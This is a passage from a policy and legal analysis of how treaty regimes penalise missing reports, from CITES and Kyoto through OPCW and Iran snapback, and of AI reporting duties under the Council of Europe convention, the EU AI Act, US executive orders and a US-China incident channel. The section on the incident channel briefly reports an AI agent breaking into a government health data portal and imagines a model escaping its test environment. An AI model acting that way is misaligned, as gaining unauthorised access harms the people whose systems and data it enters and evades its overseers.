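A defender of reciprocity can blame the war in Ukraine for reciprocity's failure here. According to Parsie, Russia's foreign ministry said that the suspension could be reversed if the United States made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation", and Parsie thinks Russia wanted leverage over American policy on Ukraine. If so, withholding lists of missiles could not have given Washington comparable leverage. Russia had also already shown that it could do without the lists, since it must have expected to lose American data when it stopped sending its own,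 and it had sent no inspectors for three years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2025) reports no bilateral dialogue on nuclear arms control after 2022, so the two sides also had little chance to trade one resumed duty for another.

The earlier treaty is harder to explain this way. Relations between Washington and Moscow improved enough in 2009 and 2010 for the two governments to negotiate New START, with its new inspections and data exchanges, but Russia did not resume its reports on conventional forces. NATO countries were still sending Russia their data without getting any back, and this worked no better than withholding the data did later. Because they withheld nothing until late 2011, nobody knows whether a prompt refusal would have worked while relations were better.

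Some reciprocity between Russia and the United States survived the collapse in relations. In 2023, both said they would keep announcing missile launches and observing the limits on weapons. Each has a strong interest in the launch notices, whatever it thinks of the other, because an unannounced test could look like an attack. The limits are weaker evidence of reciprocity, since the United States suspects that Russia slightly exceeded one of them.

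Withholding reports in response therefore seems to work only when the defaulting state wants the other side's reports more than what it hopes to gain by stopping its own. That is less likely when relations are hostile, but a state may also care little about the reports when relations are calmer. For example, if Norland can learn the size of Estmark's data centres from satellite photographs and company accounts, it will not give up much to get Estmark's list back.

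North Korea allowed some monitoring to resume in return for concessions. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years under the 1994 deal, and returned from 2007 to 2009 under a later one. Neither deal produced a full account of North Korea's plutonium. A government that offers concessions for reports it is already owed may also encourage other states to stop reporting.

These cases cannot show how often the fear of losing the other side's reports keeps a state from defaulting. Two of the three involve Russia, and in all three a state had already decided to stop. For most of New START's life, the United States and Russia both sent their notices, and each knew that if it stopped, the other could stop too.

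## What penalties follow when reports stop?

When one party to a treaty between two rivals stops reporting, the other has little to withhold except its own reports. Members of a larger agreement can also cut off trade, voting rights or funding, and the agreement's rules can specify in advance when this happens. Some regimes base penalties on the number of missing reports, while others decide each case by a vote in which the defaulting state's allies take part.

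### Three missed reports under CITES

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora (CITES) controls trade in listed plants and animals, such as parrots and rosewood. Member states send their trade records each year to the secretariat, which can then compile world figures for each species, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025* (2025).

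A state's report on a year's trade is due by 31 October of the next year. If a state misses three reports in a row without adequate justification, the CITES Standing Committee recommends that other members stop trading listed species with it. The members chose this penalty in 2000, eight years after they first called missing reports a major problem, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Suspension of Trade in CITES-listed Species with Somalia* (2006).

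The committee first gives each state a final 60 days to submit its missing reports. In March 2022 it warned eleven states, and eight reported in time, according to CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2023). In November 2023 it warned eleven others, and eight again met the deadline, according to CITES's *Submission of annual reports* (2025).

The secretariat announced trade suspensions for the remaining six. It lifted the one for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines the same day, after the reports arrived. Chad's suspension lasted three weeks, Brunei's almost seven weeks, Libya's fifteen months, and Sao Tome and Principe's almost three years. By November 2025 Somalia, the last of the six, no longer appeared among the countries suspended for missing reports on a list from METI, Japan's trade ministry. The only countries listed for that reason were Afghanistan, Grenada and Djibouti, whose suspensions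 dated from 2013, 2016 and 2018.

Djibouti had little trade left to lose, because CITES had advised other members since 2004 not to trade commercially with it until it had the necessary wildlife laws. Sao Tome and Principe was in the same position when its reports finally arrived. CITES's *Withdrawal of recommendation to suspend trade for non-submission of annual reports* (2025) reminded other members that a second suspension, over the country's laws, still covered all commercial trade.

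The penalty is also slow. Brunei missed the first of its three deadlines in October 2021, and the suspension came in January 2024. A state can avoid suspension by filing one report in every three. In early 2025 Burundi still owed reports for 2018 and 2022, but two separate gaps do not trigger a suspension. A state may also avoid suspension when its reports are incomplete. In 2024 the convention's Plants Committee complained that Cameroon's plant figures were missing for 2017 to 2022, yet Cameroon was not among the states facing suspension.

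Countries do not always keep reporting on time after a warning. Paraguay filed its overdue reports after the 2022 warning, but by early 2025 the secretariat again listed it as three years behind.

### Greece and emissions trading

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade emission allowances. A country could trade only if it had a reliable national system for measuring its emissions. Otherwise it could undercount them and sell allowances that it needed itself. A panel called the enforcement branch judged whether countries met this condition. The branch could penalise a country for bad emissions accounts because the targets depended on them, but for most other missing reports a country could expect only advice.

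Greece sent its emissions figures for 2005 seven months late, in November 2007. Earlier that year its environment ministry had taken over the work from one contractor, and then passed part of it to another. Expert reviewers could not establish who was responsible for what and had no chance to meet the staff who were taking over. Their report reached the compliance committee at the end of December.

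The enforcement branch heard Greece's case in March 2008 and ruled against it on 17 April by eight votes to one, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2008). Greece had sent its next figures on time, two days before the ruling. The branch held that a punctual report did not by itself show that the system behind it worked. It barred Greece from emissions trading and the protocol's two schemes for joint projects. It also gave Greece three months to produce a plan for keeping the system running when staff changed.

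In October the branch asked Greece to revise the plan. By then reviewers had visited and found the new system working, with deputies to cover for departing staff and an archive inside the ministry. The branch restored Greece's access on 13 November 2008, almost seven months after removing it, as the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008) sets out.

The branch was right not to accept one punctual report as enough. If the only official who compiles Norland's lists retires, a colleague may copy out the next list but miss the one after that. But Greece attended its hearing, admitted the reviewers and rewrote its plan, so its case is weak evidence of how a government that wants to hide something would behave.

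### Help with reporting

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, requires its members to report each year how much of these chemicals they make, import and export. When reports are missing, the protocol starts with help, because some countries have nobody to compile a report and a trade ban will not change that. The secretariat asks for the missing figures and can pass the case to a committee of ten member states. The committee makes recommendations, and the full meeting of members decides what to do.

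In 1992 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed on a list of possible responses to non-compliance. The first is assistance, which can include money, training and help with collecting data. The second is a formal caution. The last is suspending some of a country's rights and privileges under the protocol, including those that concern trade or the protocol's financial mechanism. A country can also report itself and explain why it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

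Almost every member now sends its figures. It is hard to say how much of this is due to help and how much to pressure, because the protocol's fund pays for national ozone offices and a poor country would not want to lose that money.

The Paris Agreement offers help but imposes no penalty when a country fails to submit a required climate plan or report. Its compliance committee opens a case on its own, so no government has to accuse another. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-punitive". It can talk to the country, recommend an action plan or publish findings of fact, but it cannot withdraw any of the country's rights or benefits.

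New climate plans were due in February 2025. By September only 57 of 194 parties had filed one, though more did so later in the year. Countries may comply better with other duties that carry no penalty, because these plans are pledges about future emissions and a government may be late when its ministers cannot agree on a target. A list of existing power stations or data centres would cause less domestic argument.

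### Syria's lost votes

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments can penalise another government only by voting to do so. Syria joined in 2013 and had to declare all its chemical weapons and the facilities that made and stored them. Inspectors later found that its declaration was inaccurate and incomplete.

In April 2020 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, reported on three attacks on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. They found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used the nerve agent sarin in two of them and chlorine in the third. According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (Abdulghany, 2026), the OPCW's Executive Council inferred from the attacks that Syria had not declared its whole programme. In July 2020 the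 Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the rest, but Syria did not.

In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Syria could no longer vote, stand for the Executive Council or hold office in the organisation. It still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. No member had faced this sanction before, according to Newsday, but the vote Syria lost was only one of 193. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the measure "largely symbolic".

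Bashar al-Assad's government never supplied the missing declarations, and Syria began to cooperate fully only after that government fell in December 2024. The new government opened sites and records to inspectors, who found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. On 15 June 2026 it amended the 2013 declaration. It also sends monthly reports on the destruction of the old programme (OPCW, 2026).

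Under the 2021 decision, Syria was to regain its rights only after the OPCW's director-general reported that the country had completed every measure the Executive Council had demanded. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the OPCW's members instead let the Council restore the rights in light of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. At the end of June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the OPCW had raised were still open. The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal by Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored.

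That was sensible, because waiting for the last answer would have penalised the officials who were opening the files. The new reports came from a change of government, so they cannot be credited to the suspension. Syria is also a poor precedent for penalising missing reports, because the members acted eight years after the false declaration and only after investigators had blamed Syria for gas attacks.

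### How snapback avoids a veto

The UN Security Council can impose much heavier penalties than the OPCW, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. When the Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, Western governments wanted to be able to restore them even if Russia or China objected. Security Council Resolution 2231 (2015) therefore made the return of sanctions the default rule, in four steps:

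1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance by another participant. Nobody has to confirm the claim.
2. A 30-day clock starts. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution, which needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto.
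4. If the Council has not adopted it when the 30 days end, the earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

Russia and China cannot veto the return of sanctions, because the sanctions return unless the Security Council adopts a resolution to keep them lifted. To pass that resolution, Russia and China would need nine votes and no veto from Britain, France or the United States.

The first step, giving notice, can still cause a dispute. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, two years after leaving the deal. Most Council members replied that it was no longer a participant and treated its notice as having no effect.

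France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had never left the deal, gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's violations. The option was due to expire seven weeks later. The three countries offered to postpone the return of sanctions if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium.

On 9 September Iran signed the Cairo agreement on restarting inspections. The Europeans considered it insufficient because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, Arms Control Today reported, so the resolution fell five votes short and failed without a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September, together with bans on uranium enrichment and missile development.

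Iran's president called the step "unfair, unjust, and illegal". Iran, Russia and China say it had no legal effect. They argue that the three European governments had no right to trigger snapback because those governments had stopped keeping their own commitments under the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also hold that Resolution 2231 and its restrictions expired in October 2025.

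The argument about the Europeans' conduct has some basis in the Danube dams case, where Hungary's own breach counted against it. But Resolution 2231 requires only that a participant notify the Council, not that it has met its own obligations, so the European reading fits the text better. In practice, though, Russia and China can decline to enforce sanctions they do not recognise, and the Council cannot compel them to enforce the sanctions without a vote that they could veto.

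The return of sanctions under snapback did not get Iran to resume reporting either. Iran responded by suspending the Cairo agreement, which it had signed twelve days into the 30-day period before they took effect. The threat of sanctions seems to have achieved more than their return, though other pressures were also at work that month.

### Which features bring reports back?

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Delay | Penalty | Did reporting resume? |
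|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | Three annual reports missing in a row | Standing Committee | Over two years from the first missed deadline | Advice to other members to stop trade in listed species | 16 of 22 states reported within 60 days of a warning, and the other six had left the list by November 2025 |
| Kyoto Protocol | Reviewers find a fault in a country's emissions accounts | Enforcement branch | Under four months for Greece | Loss of emissions trading | Yes, and Greece regained access in seven months |
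| Montreal Protocol | Missing data or another breach | Meeting of all members | Not fixed | Help, then caution, then loss of privileges | Almost all members now report |
| Paris Agreement | Missing plan or report | Compliance committee | None set | None | 57 of 194 plans by September 2025, and more later |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | For Syria, chemical attacks and a false declaration | Conference of all members | Nine months from the Council's demand | Loss of votes and offices | Only after a change of government |
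| Snapback | A participant's claim of significant non-performance | Nobody, unless the Council votes to keep sanctions lifted | 30 days | Return of UN sanctions | No |

Triggers that need no vote do not explain the successes. Snapback is the most automatic of the six penalties, yet Iran did not resume reporting, while Greece complied even though the Kyoto panel had to vote on its case. A fixed trigger does make a penalty faster and harder to dismiss as political. Snapback took 30 days, whereas the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and did not report it to the Security Council until September 2026. CITES warned Iran in the same round as Saint Lucia and Mongolia, for the same three missing reports.

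The benefit that a regime can withhold seems to matter more, especially when that benefit depends on the missing information. If a country stops recording its parrot exports, importers cannot tell whether the trade is wiping out the species. If it cannot count its emissions, buyers cannot trust its allowances. Refusing to trade is a precaution as well as a punishment, so even governments that have no dispute with the country have a reason to join in. A vote at the OPCW does not depend on honest declarations in this way.

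Comparing two kinds of report within CITES could be a better test than any comparison between treaties. CITES members must also report every two years on how they carry out the convention, and as of 2017 CITES had taken no measures against states that failed to do so. If the same governments file their annual reports much more reliably, the trade penalty is probably the reason.

But the value of the benefit cannot be the whole explanation. Relief from UN sanctions was worth far more to Iran than trade in wildlife, and Iran gave it up. Iran and Syria were among the eleven states that CITES warned in March 2022, and both sent their wildlife reports within the 60 days. At the time, Iran was withholding additional information that it had given inspectors until 2021, and the OPCW had suspended Syria's voting rights almost a year earlier. The two governments could meet a reporting deadline when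 the report revealed nothing they wanted to hide. Much of the success of CITES and the Kyoto Protocol probably comes from requiring information that most governments don't mind giving.

Help matters for states that are willing but unable to report. Greece's trouble began with a change of contractor, and Afghanistan has had more urgent problems than wildlife statistics since 2013. Penalizing such states without helping them may only make their situation worse. Training would not have persuaded an unwilling government, such as Assad's in Syria, to declare its sarin.

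Norland's neighbours would therefore need to find out why a list is missing before they choose a response. If the official who compiled it has retired, a 60-day warning and the loan of a statistician would probably be enough. They could also agree in advance to stop licensing exports of AI chips to any party whose list is overdue, since they can't tell where new chips will go if they don't know where the old ones are. They would have to act much sooner than CITES does, because the inspectorate would miss twelve quarterly lists in the three years that CITES allows.

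A chip ban would have less effect on a country that makes its own chips or has a large data centre to hide. Finke expects an AI agreement to put only minor material pressure on the great powers, unless the parties could shut down each other's AI systems, and thinks these powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Syria had been accused for years of gassing its own people before it lost its voting rights, and the damage to its reputation did not lead it to make a full declaration.

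## Which AI reporting duties do states owe, and can they narrow them?

A state can face a penalty for missing reports only if it has a duty to report, and governments have accepted few such duties on AI. The first binding AI treaty has not yet taken effect. Members of the European Union (EU) do owe the Union reports on AI, and they are less free to stop than they would be under ordinary treaty law. The United States has ended the main AI reports its government used to receive, and its promise to exchange warnings with China is political and not legally binding.

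### The Council of Europe convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature. Under Article 24, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter". The report describes how the party has applied the convention to its public authorities and addressed the risks that private companies create, and the Conference decides the report's format.

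A government could fulfil this duty without naming any AI model or data centre, because the report is about laws and policies. Article 25 is closer to a duty to warn, since it requires parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have come up in research or in private companies. But the article sets no deadline, and parties need to exchange this information only "as appropriate", so a party that never sent any could say it had never thought it appropriate.

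The convention also excludes much of the AI activity that other states would most want to know about. A party need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security, provided those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the duty to exchange information still applies to this research.

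A party can claim that an activity concerns national security without anyone's approval, and it need not say that it has left anything out. The nuclear rules on submarine fuel are stricter, because a state must tell the IAEA how much material it is taking out of safeguards. If Norland joined the convention and its intelligence service ran a large model, Norland could omit the model from its report, and readers would not know anything was missing.

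Each party must also declare whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies in full or take "other appropriate measures". Norway and the EU have chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch government's treaty database page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl). A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, regretted that the draft convention did not cover companies and public bodies equally, but hoped that the reporting duty and peer pressure would bring progress over time.

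A party may lawfully narrow its duties by amending its declaration, which it can do at any time. Norway, for example, could replace its promise to apply the full obligations to companies with a promise to take other measures, and its next report would then have less to cover. Norway would still have to address the risks from companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The Council of Europe (2024) confirms in its explanatory report that parties have some flexibility in how they carry out the convention and may rely on existing laws.

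The convention sets no penalty for a missing report. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so one state cannot take another to court without the other's consent. A 2024 summary on LexBlog, a site for lawyers' commentary, called the chance of enforcement against a party "remote".

A party can also leave easily. It may denounce the convention at any time, and its membership ends on the first day of the month after three months have passed since it gave notice. If Norland became a party on 1 January 2028, its first report would be due by the end of 2029. If it then gave notice in August 2029, it would leave on 1 December without having reported.

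No state owes a report yet, because the convention takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June 2026, among them the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. By late October only the EU had ratified. The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. Even if all four arrived in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027, and the first reports would be due in 2029.

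Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that until they ratify, signatories need only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The Hungarian article draws on work by Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far serves mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing, and several may hesitate to ratify because the Conference of the Parties would then start to interpret the text and monitor how they apply it. If so, even this light reporting duty may deter some of them.

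### What EU members must report

The EU's AI Act of 2024 binds all 27 member states directly. It requires national authorities to send several kinds of report to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

| Subject of the report | When it is due |
|---|---|
| Money and staff of the authorities that enforce the Act | By 2 August 2025, then every two years |
| Serious incidents that companies have reported to the authority | Immediately |
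| Banned AI practices found during the year, and the response | Every year |
| Police use of live facial recognition and similar tools in public places | Every year |
| Fines imposed under the Act | Every year |

These reports contain more information than the Council of Europe's would, but they still concern enforcement. No government has to list its largest data centres or describe the models its own agencies are building. Companies that supply the most capable models report directly to the Commission, so a national government cannot block that information by not reporting.

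The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence agency lends its image-recognition system to a city police force for ordinary burglary cases, the Act therefore applies to that use.

Article 346 of the EU's main treaty goes further: no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to the essential interests of its security. The Court of Justice of the EU, the Union's highest court, has read the article narrowly, although the wording seems to let each government judge for itself. In *Commission v Finland* (2009), Finland used this security exception to defend importing military equipment without paying customs duties to the Union. The court held that a state must prove it needs the exception. It also noted that the officials who handle sensitive customs data have a duty of confidentiality.

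If the Commission sued, a member state that had withheld AI incident notices on security grounds would therefore have to persuade a court that it was justified. It might succeed for an incident that revealed how its army defends a network, but it would find it harder to justify withholding the number of staff at its AI regulator.

### Why a member may not stop its reports in reply

Under general treaty law, a state may sometimes suspend a duty or take a countermeasure when another party breaks its promises. EU members have given up this option among themselves. In the leading case, *Commission v Luxembourg and Belgium* (1964), the Commission took the two countries to court for imposing a special charge on import licences for certain milk products. They replied that the Council, in which national ministers make EU law, had failed to set up common rules for the dairy market on time. They argued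 that international law lets a party withhold its own performance when another party's failure injures it.

The court rejected this. It held that the treaty creates mutual obligations between states and also sets up a legal order with its own procedures for finding and penalising breaches. Member states therefore "shall not take the law into their own hands" unless the treaty expressly provides otherwise.

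The 1964 case concerned an alleged failure by an EU institution. In *Hedley Lomas* (1996), the court applied the same rule to a failure by another member state. The United Kingdom had refused to license exports of live sheep to Spain because it believed that Spanish slaughterhouses were breaking EU rules on stunning animals. The court held that a member state may not adopt corrective or protective measures on its own authority against another member's breach. If France stopped reporting AI incidents, Germany could not do what the United States did under New START and withhold its own reports in response.

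Germany could complain to the Commission or go to court. In the usual procedure, called infringement proceedings, the Commission sends the government a letter setting out the suspected breach. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a formal opinion with a deadline, and after that it may sue. One member state may also sue another, but it must take the matter to the Commission first.

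The first judgment normally only declares the breach. If the state does not comply, the Commission can return to court and ask for a lump sum, a regular penalty payment or both. The court can impose these penalties in the first judgment when a government fails to notify the laws it must pass under an EU directive. But the AI Act is a regulation, so a government that missed its AI reports would normally be fined only after a second judgment. In December 2020 the court found that Hungary had broken EU asylum rules. In June 2024 it fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus 1 million euros for each day until it complied.

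The court can act faster when waiting would cause serious harm. In February 2021 the Czech Republic sued Poland over the Turów coal mine near their border. In May the court ordered Poland to stop mining until it had decided the case. Poland kept mining, and in September the court imposed a penalty of 500,000 euros a day. The two governments settled in February 2022, and the Commission deducted the accumulated penalties from Poland's EU funds.

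That power to deduct makes the ban on self-help tolerable. A state that gives up the right to retaliate needs someone else to make the defaulter pay, and the Commission can do so because it handles large sums that most members want. Few other treaty bodies could do this. The weak point is the Commission's willingness to sue. Several governments, including Germany's, missed the August 2025 deadline for designating the authorities that enforce the AI Act. When many members are late at once, the Commission may prefer to remind them rather than sue, and a government that misses a staffing report can expect any fine to take years.

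### A delay that all members share

The EU can lawfully reduce its members' duties for a time by amending its own laws, as it did with the AI Act. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide on welfare payments, were due to start on 2 August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices. Companies and several governments complained that the technical standards were not ready. The EU then passed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

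Companies that supply high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, which pass the reports on to the Commission. If the rules that define a high-risk system start sixteen months late, these reports will in practice start late too.

The Omnibus could lawfully postpone the high-risk rules by sixteen months because the European Parliament and the Council passed it by the same procedure that had created those rules. A single government that had decided in July 2026 to ignore the rules for that long would have broken EU law. The postponement covers every member state, so no government gains an advantage by reporting less than its neighbours.

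The new dates are fixed, so the duties take effect without another vote. The Commission had first proposed starting the rules once standards were ready, and no later than the same two dates. Fixed dates are easier for outsiders to check, though Parliament and the Council can move them again. Until the duties apply, people rejected by a faulty hiring system have less protection, and regulators learn less about such failures.

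A party that carries out a treaty through domestic law can reduce what it does under the treaty by amending that law. When the EU ratified the Council of Europe convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Two months later, it postponed part of that Act through the Omnibus. This did not breach the convention, because the convention was not in force.

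### How the United States ended the reports it received

A government can also stop requiring reports. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to describe their plans, how they protected the model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

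Companies also had to report the location and total power of any computing cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second in theory. The two thresholds fit together, as a short calculation shows:

training time at full speed = 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, the same training run would take about 29 days. The government would therefore have known about any single site where a company could, in about a month or less, train a reportable model.

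In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Each quarter, companies would have had to tell the bureau about any reportable training run or cluster that was under way or planned within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. After filing a report, a company would have had to report any changes, or confirm that there were none, for the next seven quarters. This would have made it easier to spot a company that had silently stopped complying, because even a company with no changes would have had to file.

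President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his new AI policy. The bureau never finalized the quarterly reporting rule.

The reports ended because one president had created the duty by executive order and the next, Trump, could cancel it the same way. No company had failed to report, and no other country lost a report it was entitled to. If Congress had written the duty into a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it. If an international agreement had required the United States to give other governments a quarterly list of large clusters, Trump could still have revoked the domestic order, but his officials would then have had to get the figures another way or put the country in breach.

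No general federal duty to report large training runs or AI incidents has replaced the order. Triolo advises both governments to set up incident reporting at home first, which implies that the federal government still lacks it. California and New York have passed laws requiring some reports from developers, but these do not oblige the federal government to share what it learns.

### The US-China incident channel

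When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". The dates differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text.

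The published promise to establish a channel includes no definition of an incident and no deadline for a government to send a warning. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would operate the channel on each side.

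Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning to Beijing, while Chan's might not have if the agent did no serious damage.

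Without a threshold, neither government can easily show that the other has narrowed its reporting, because there may have been no accidents to report in a year without warnings.

The governments also have to protect the information they exchange. Triolo thought this would decide whether the channel lasts. A warning that a model has escaped its test environment could reveal what the model can do and where the company's security is weak. The recipient is the sender's main competitor, so each side has a reason to delay its warnings and keep them short.

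Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, but it is less clear whether the AI dialogue convened. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that nine days before the meeting Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Accounts of the summit describe what the presidents said about AI but appear to mention no separate session of officials and no date for opening the channel.

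Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had explained what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. It is even harder to hold a government to an unwritten promise, because the two sides can later disagree about what it was.

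### Why stopping the warnings would breach no treaty

The Vienna Convention applies to written interstate agreements governed by international law. The test is whether the states meant to bind themselves legally, and a document's title does not settle this. In two cases, the International Court of Justice looked at the document's wording and the circumstances. In *Qatar v Bahrain* (1994), it held that minutes signed by foreign ministers at a meeting were a binding agreement, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), it found that a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers did not commit their countries to take their dispute to the court.

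The September announcement looks much more like a political commitment than a treaty. The two governments issued separate texts with different terms, and the published wording sets no detailed duties and no procedure for disputes or withdrawal. The words "agreed to establish" could create an obligation, but only to set up a channel, which a government could do without ever sending a warning through it.

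China could therefore stop sending warnings without any of the legal grounds that Norland needs for its April letter. This is a realistic worry because China and the United States are already in dispute over chip exports. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected. China could suspend the channel in protest without giving notice or proving a breach. The United States could stop its own warnings in response without meeting the conditions for a countermeasure, since it would be breaking no legal duty either.

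Because the channel would not be legally binding, Trump and Xi could agree on it at a summit without waiting for the Senate to approve a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, still needs four more ratifications two years after it opened for signature. The channel may also last without legal force if both sides find it useful. But because neither side would be obliged to use it, it would be least reliable when relations are bad, which is when an unexplained intrusion by an AI agent is most likely to look like an attack.

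A government that stays silent might still breach a different rule. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships. No treaty between the two countries required a warning. The court relied on general principles, including a state's duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. If Chinese officials knew that an agent running in a Chinese data centre was about to disable American hospitals, the United States could argue that the same duty applied. No court has yet tested that argument for AI. The duty would also cover only dangers a government knew about, so it would give officials little reason to ask their companies for reports.

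## Can an AI developer suspend or narrow its own reporting?

The EU, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report to a regulator. None of these laws lets a company suspend its reports, and only countries can plead changed circumstances or take countermeasures. But a company can lawfully report less by disputing whether a rule covers its model, redacting parts of a document or, in California, choosing a slower schedule. It can also drop any voluntary commitment.

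### What the EU requires

The AI Act's heaviest reporting duties apply to companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These models are at least as capable as the most advanced ones and have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's cancelled order.

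A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will (*Article 52*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act). Companies usually learn this before they reach the threshold because, as the Act explains in a passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes considerable planning and companies set aside the computing power in advance. If a company commits enough chips in March for a run that will cross the threshold in July, its notice is due by mid-April at the latest. The report is therefore due at the planning stage, as it is under modified Code 3.1.

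A company may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. But it has to send its arguments with the notification, so it cannot use the dispute as a reason not to notify. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the classification stands. The article does not say that a company may put off its other duties while it waits for an answer.

A company that never notifies the Commission may still have its model classified, because the Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The company must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons for the request. These rules are stricter than the self-declared flexibility of the Paris Agreement.

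The duty to report serious incidents is less exact. Article 55 (activeMind.legal) requires companies to report relevant information about these incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems does not cover general-purpose models. A company that takes five weeks to report can therefore say that it was still investigating, and the Commission would have to show that five weeks was too long.

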